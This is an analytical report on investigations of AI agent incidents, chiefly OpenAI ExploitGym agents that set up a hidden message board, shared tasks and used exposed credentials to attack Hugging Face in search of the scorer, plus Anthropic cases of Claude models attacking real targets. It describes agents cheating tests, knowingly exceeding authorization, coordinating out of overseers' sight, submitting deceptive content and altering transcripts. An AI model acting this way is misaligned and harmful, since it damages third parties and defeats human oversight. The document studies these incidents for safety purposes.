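The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of them. It meant to isolate them from one another, but on July 8 some found they could leave messages in a store of software packages they all used. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board by July 13, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

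On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents turned to attacking the company, and about 700 took part in all. A large share of them stopped running early on July 12, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

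### What the servers recorded

Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for the technical details of the attack. Server records can establish which systems the agents reached and when, and can also be used to check the transcripts. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on July 13, and in the transcripts from that day agents wrote that their credentials had stopped working.

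These records are much less useful for explaining why the agents did it. An agent that downloads a private dataset to copy the answers leaves the same log entry as one that wants to know how the test works or one that plans to sell the data. Someone who had only the server logs would probably have concluded that the motive was theft, because that is why people usually break into such systems.

### The aims the agents stated

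Wijk and colleagues used a language model to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled every motive it found in each agent's reasoning, so one agent could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer, the program that marks the task, or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
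| Get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents expressed both of the first two motives (97 + 89 − 100). Davidson's question is then which of these reasons they acted on. The labeling model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30%. But Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent could want records of earlier attempts because they might reveal how the scorer worked.

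The agents' situation is better evidence of what they were trying to do than the labels are. Within hours of finding the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. An answer key would therefore have told them little, but they had a strong reason to find out what the scorer would accept. So the conclusion that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer seems right, even if the 60% figure is rough.

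Ward and colleagues' definition suggests directly testing whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if someone had given them the scorer's code. Nobody could run this test on HPIM, because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it after the attack. The researchers could still test GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to HPIM.

The reasons were also sometimes vaguer than the table suggests. One agent, which later became a coordinator of the attack, noted that an earlier search of some logs had found nothing but hoped other logs might contain something new. Agents often joined with only a general hope of finding something interesting to share.

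In the transcript samples that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This matters for whether the attack counts as overreach in METR's sense, which requires an agent to exceed its limits knowingly. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another acknowledged the limits but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

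### A message that needs its history

The first message on the main board was:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

On its own, this is about as hard to understand as the remark about the wild duck at MacIntyre's bus stop. Wijk and colleagues could explain it because they had the transcript of the agent that wrote it. "PhaseOne" comes from the name of the agent's target program, and ARV010841 is the bug it was supposed to use. "No consumer" means no other part of the program used what the bug produced, so the bug could not lead to the flag.

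The agent had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries in the package store, and had tried to use this to cheat. It had since concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that other agents were using the store and reasoned that some might have the same task, so it was asking these unfamiliar agents for help.

All of this is consistent with the model-and-input position, since the facts that explain the message were in the agent's own transcript. But the example shows that an outsider who reads an action without the steps before it may not be able to tell what kind of action it is.

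Other agents understood such messages almost immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared the background because their models and tasks were the same or similar. The human readers first took "PHASEONE", which kept appearing on the board, for a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name.

### How goals passed between agents

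The agent that wrote the first message called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could "take over research" and posted a file of its findings. In its reasoning, the newcomer described PHASEONE10841 as a predecessor. It thanked PHASEONE10841 and carried on.

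The successor became one of the main organizers on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. PHASEONE10841 had also wrongly told the successor that the flags they could calculate were useless because the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. We therefore need the hand-over to explain why the successor spent days organizing ways to deceive the scorer, although the task instructions could have given it the same idea.

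The search for credentials also began with a request. On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone could get in. The agent that found the credentials about a day later was apparently working on an assignment from a third agent. Someone who read only the finder's transcript could see that it was carrying out an assignment, but would need other agents' transcripts to learn where the assignment came from. Wijk and colleagues built much of their account by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

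This is consistent with the screening-off argument, because each message affected an agent only after it entered that agent's context. But explaining why 700 agents attacked the same company requires looking beyond any single context to how the idea spread.

### Rules that the agents made for themselves

The agents also developed rules. One agent could be the "owner" of a shared resource, and others could tell it to hold or could veto a plan. In one case, an agent with access to an email account that wasn't its own considered writing to the owner of a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent, apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

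We can't explain why the agent did not send the email without mentioning the veto. Just as nobody can steal a base without the rules of baseball, to use Rawls's example, nobody can veto a plan without a practice that makes objections binding, and the agents had invented one within days. The practice didn't always work well. Another agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

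Some agents also made commitments that put them at a disadvantage. In an example from Wijk and colleagues, an agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It tried to put the experiment off, but another agent urged it to keep its word because the results could help hundreds of others. The agent wrote that it would keep the promise, though the researchers could not confirm that it did. This decision would look like a malfunction if we tried to explain it only by the agent's own score.

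The board therefore worked as a second institutional setting that competed with OpenAI's. Some agents that noticed something alarming reported it to the board. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. One wrote that there was no user to notify.

### Impossible tasks and an imagined scorer

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. These tasks were included by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is usable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks.

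This explains well why those agents tried to cheat rather than solve their task, but not why they ended up on the board when others did not. Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks. Then 6,000 to 8,000 would have had an impossible task, several times as many as ever used the board. Differences in budget or model may account for some of the gap. Wijk and colleagues could not easily check this, because nearly all their transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board. They had no comparable set of agents that had faced an impossible task and given up.

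Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in. Whether an agent attacked Hugging Face seems to have depended largely on whether it was on the board at the time.

The agents attacked mainly because of a mistaken belief about the test. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed that a model would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended weakness. They attacked another company to look for clues about this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

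This supports the causal theorist's reply to MacIntyre, that a setting affects what an agent decides only through the agent's beliefs about it. The scorer that the agents imagined influenced the attack, not the real one. An investigator still needs to know about the real scorer, because it affects what can be concluded from the explanation. If OpenAI had told the agents how it would score them, they might not have attacked Hugging Face. But they might also have cheated easily, leaving OpenAI with a meaningless high score.

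### The board that came back

According to OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks, agents gained administrator access to the package store on June 26 and were already using it to leave messages. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of tests, and switched to a new copy of the store on July 6. It told Wijk and colleagues that the switch had erased every message. On July 7 it allowed the experiments to restart.

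By the following afternoon, agents were leaving messages for one another again. A few hours later, PHASEONE10841 set up what became the main board, without knowing about the first one. If the erasure was complete, no text from the June board could have given the agents the idea. OpenAI had in effect removed part of the deployment history but left much of the situation in place, and the behavior returned within about a day.

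This makes the board look like the cracking of Jackson and Pettit's glass container. If PHASEONE10841 hadn't started it, some other agent probably would have. Smaller inventions happened more than once too. Two agents seem to have thought of personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, before a third copied the idea. (The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the order of events. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.)

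But a new package store does not change a model's weights. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training rewarded runs in which agents benefited from sharing answers, events in May could have made the July agents more likely to look for one another, and training would be a structuring cause of the board. One researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the July agents accepted assignments from strangers.

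Alternatively, most capable agents may think of leaving a message when they have an impossible task and a shared store. Other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, which gives this explanation some support. One could test the two explanations by giving the same tasks and store to a model that had never encountered a message board in training. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue the question because training was outside the scope of their investigation, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used HPIM.

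### Six days and seven questions

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions in advance: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigation left out three topics from METR's general proposal, namely whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

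Under these terms, the researchers could look for causes in the test, because one of the questions was about it, but not in training. The report's emphasis on impossible tasks and the imagined scorer is therefore weak evidence that the test mattered more than training.

One criticism of the arrangement is that it let OpenAI take credit for an independent investigation while controlling its scope. Critics would prefer something like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate air crashes in the United States without an airline's permission. OpenAI's defenders can point out that it invited the researchers back twice after they raised problems with the data. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and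 revised their report considerably.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers of other reports sometimes see less of the important evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR published its November 2026 findings on how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

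OpenAI also published a report on the attack. The outside researchers did not see it before publication or check its claims. It drew partly on their findings, so agreement between the two reports is not necessarily independent confirmation.

### What the readers of the transcripts could miss

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

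The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit something malicious to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacking agent had approval from the message board. The second analysis agent had accepted the board as an authority, as the agents in the attack did.

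GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. They therefore warn that their report may be too charitable about the agents' reasons or exaggerate how well the agents worked together.

The records also had gaps. Wijk and colleagues believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Transcripts are normally the best evidence of what an agent did, but here the agents had some control over them.

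### Re-running the model

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during security tests. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it open. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

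In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief in a simulation had been the reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have had a larger effect.

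Anthropic also showed each result from the run to separate instances of Mythos 5 without the earlier steps. These instances were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. The weights were the same, so the difference must have come from the context. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, that model went ahead much less often. The two agents had therefore done similar things for different reasons, and re-running the models helped to distinguish those reasons.

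A later case separates the model from its history even more clearly. During a UK AISI test in July, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. When Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack, the model began the attack in 83% of replays. When the researchers edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed, the rate fell to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and attributes it to the model's progress notes, in which it had treated the plan as already justified.

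Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic also tested three other models under similar conditions, and that they began the attack in 0 to 13% of replays. Both news reports give the 13% figure, but for different comparisons, so one of them may have confused the two. If both reports are right, the model's dispositions and its notes each made a large difference, and a complete explanation has to include both.

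We don't know how the Hugging Face attackers would have responded to such changes. Many wrote that their peers were taking part, for example, but nobody has removed that remark or the evidence for it and checked whether they still joined. OpenAI understandably locked HPIM away, but even with access to the model, re-running one agent would require a copy of the message board as it was when that agent acted, and re-running the whole attack would take hundreds of agents.

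### METR's investigation of Anthropic's agents

Anthropic announced in September that METR would independently investigate its four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are considerably broader than those at OpenAI. The investigation was useful before it properly began, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

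According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 5 report concerns the pace of Anthropic's research and is separate from the work on the hacking incidents, including this investigation.

Broader access may still not reveal where the behavior came from. Anthropic searched its own training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence and found no single root cause. Examples of such reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced the biased reasoning, which points to a possible remedy but doesn't explain how the problem arose.

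### Which accounts fit the attack

Anscombe's question applies well to the attacking agents. An agent asked why it was searching Hugging Face's systems could have answered that it was looking for clues about the scorer, which it wanted in order to pass an impossible task. The transcripts contain much of this series of reasons. But the investigators needed HPIM to answer Davidson's question.

MacIntyre's claim that we need settings and their histories to explain actions is convincing for the hand-over of notes, the veto and the search for credentials. His idea of a single life story doesn't help here, because PHASEONE10841 started the board and the search for credentials, but its successor and later agents did much of what followed. The attack is therefore explained by the board's history rather than by any one agent's. The board also returned after OpenAI had erased the old messages, which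 suggests that some of the explanation doesn't depend on the details of any particular history.

Wijk and colleagues had no record that answered several other questions:

- Did training teach the agents to look for one another and accept assignments?
- Why did OpenAI restart the tests with a store in which agents could still find one another's messages? Its safeguards were outside the scope of the investigation.
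- Why did some agents think that Hugging Face might be hosting their target programs?
- Would the agents have done something worse if it had seemed useful?
- Why did so many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stop within a short time on July 12? The researchers suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they do not know what it was or whether anyone intended it.
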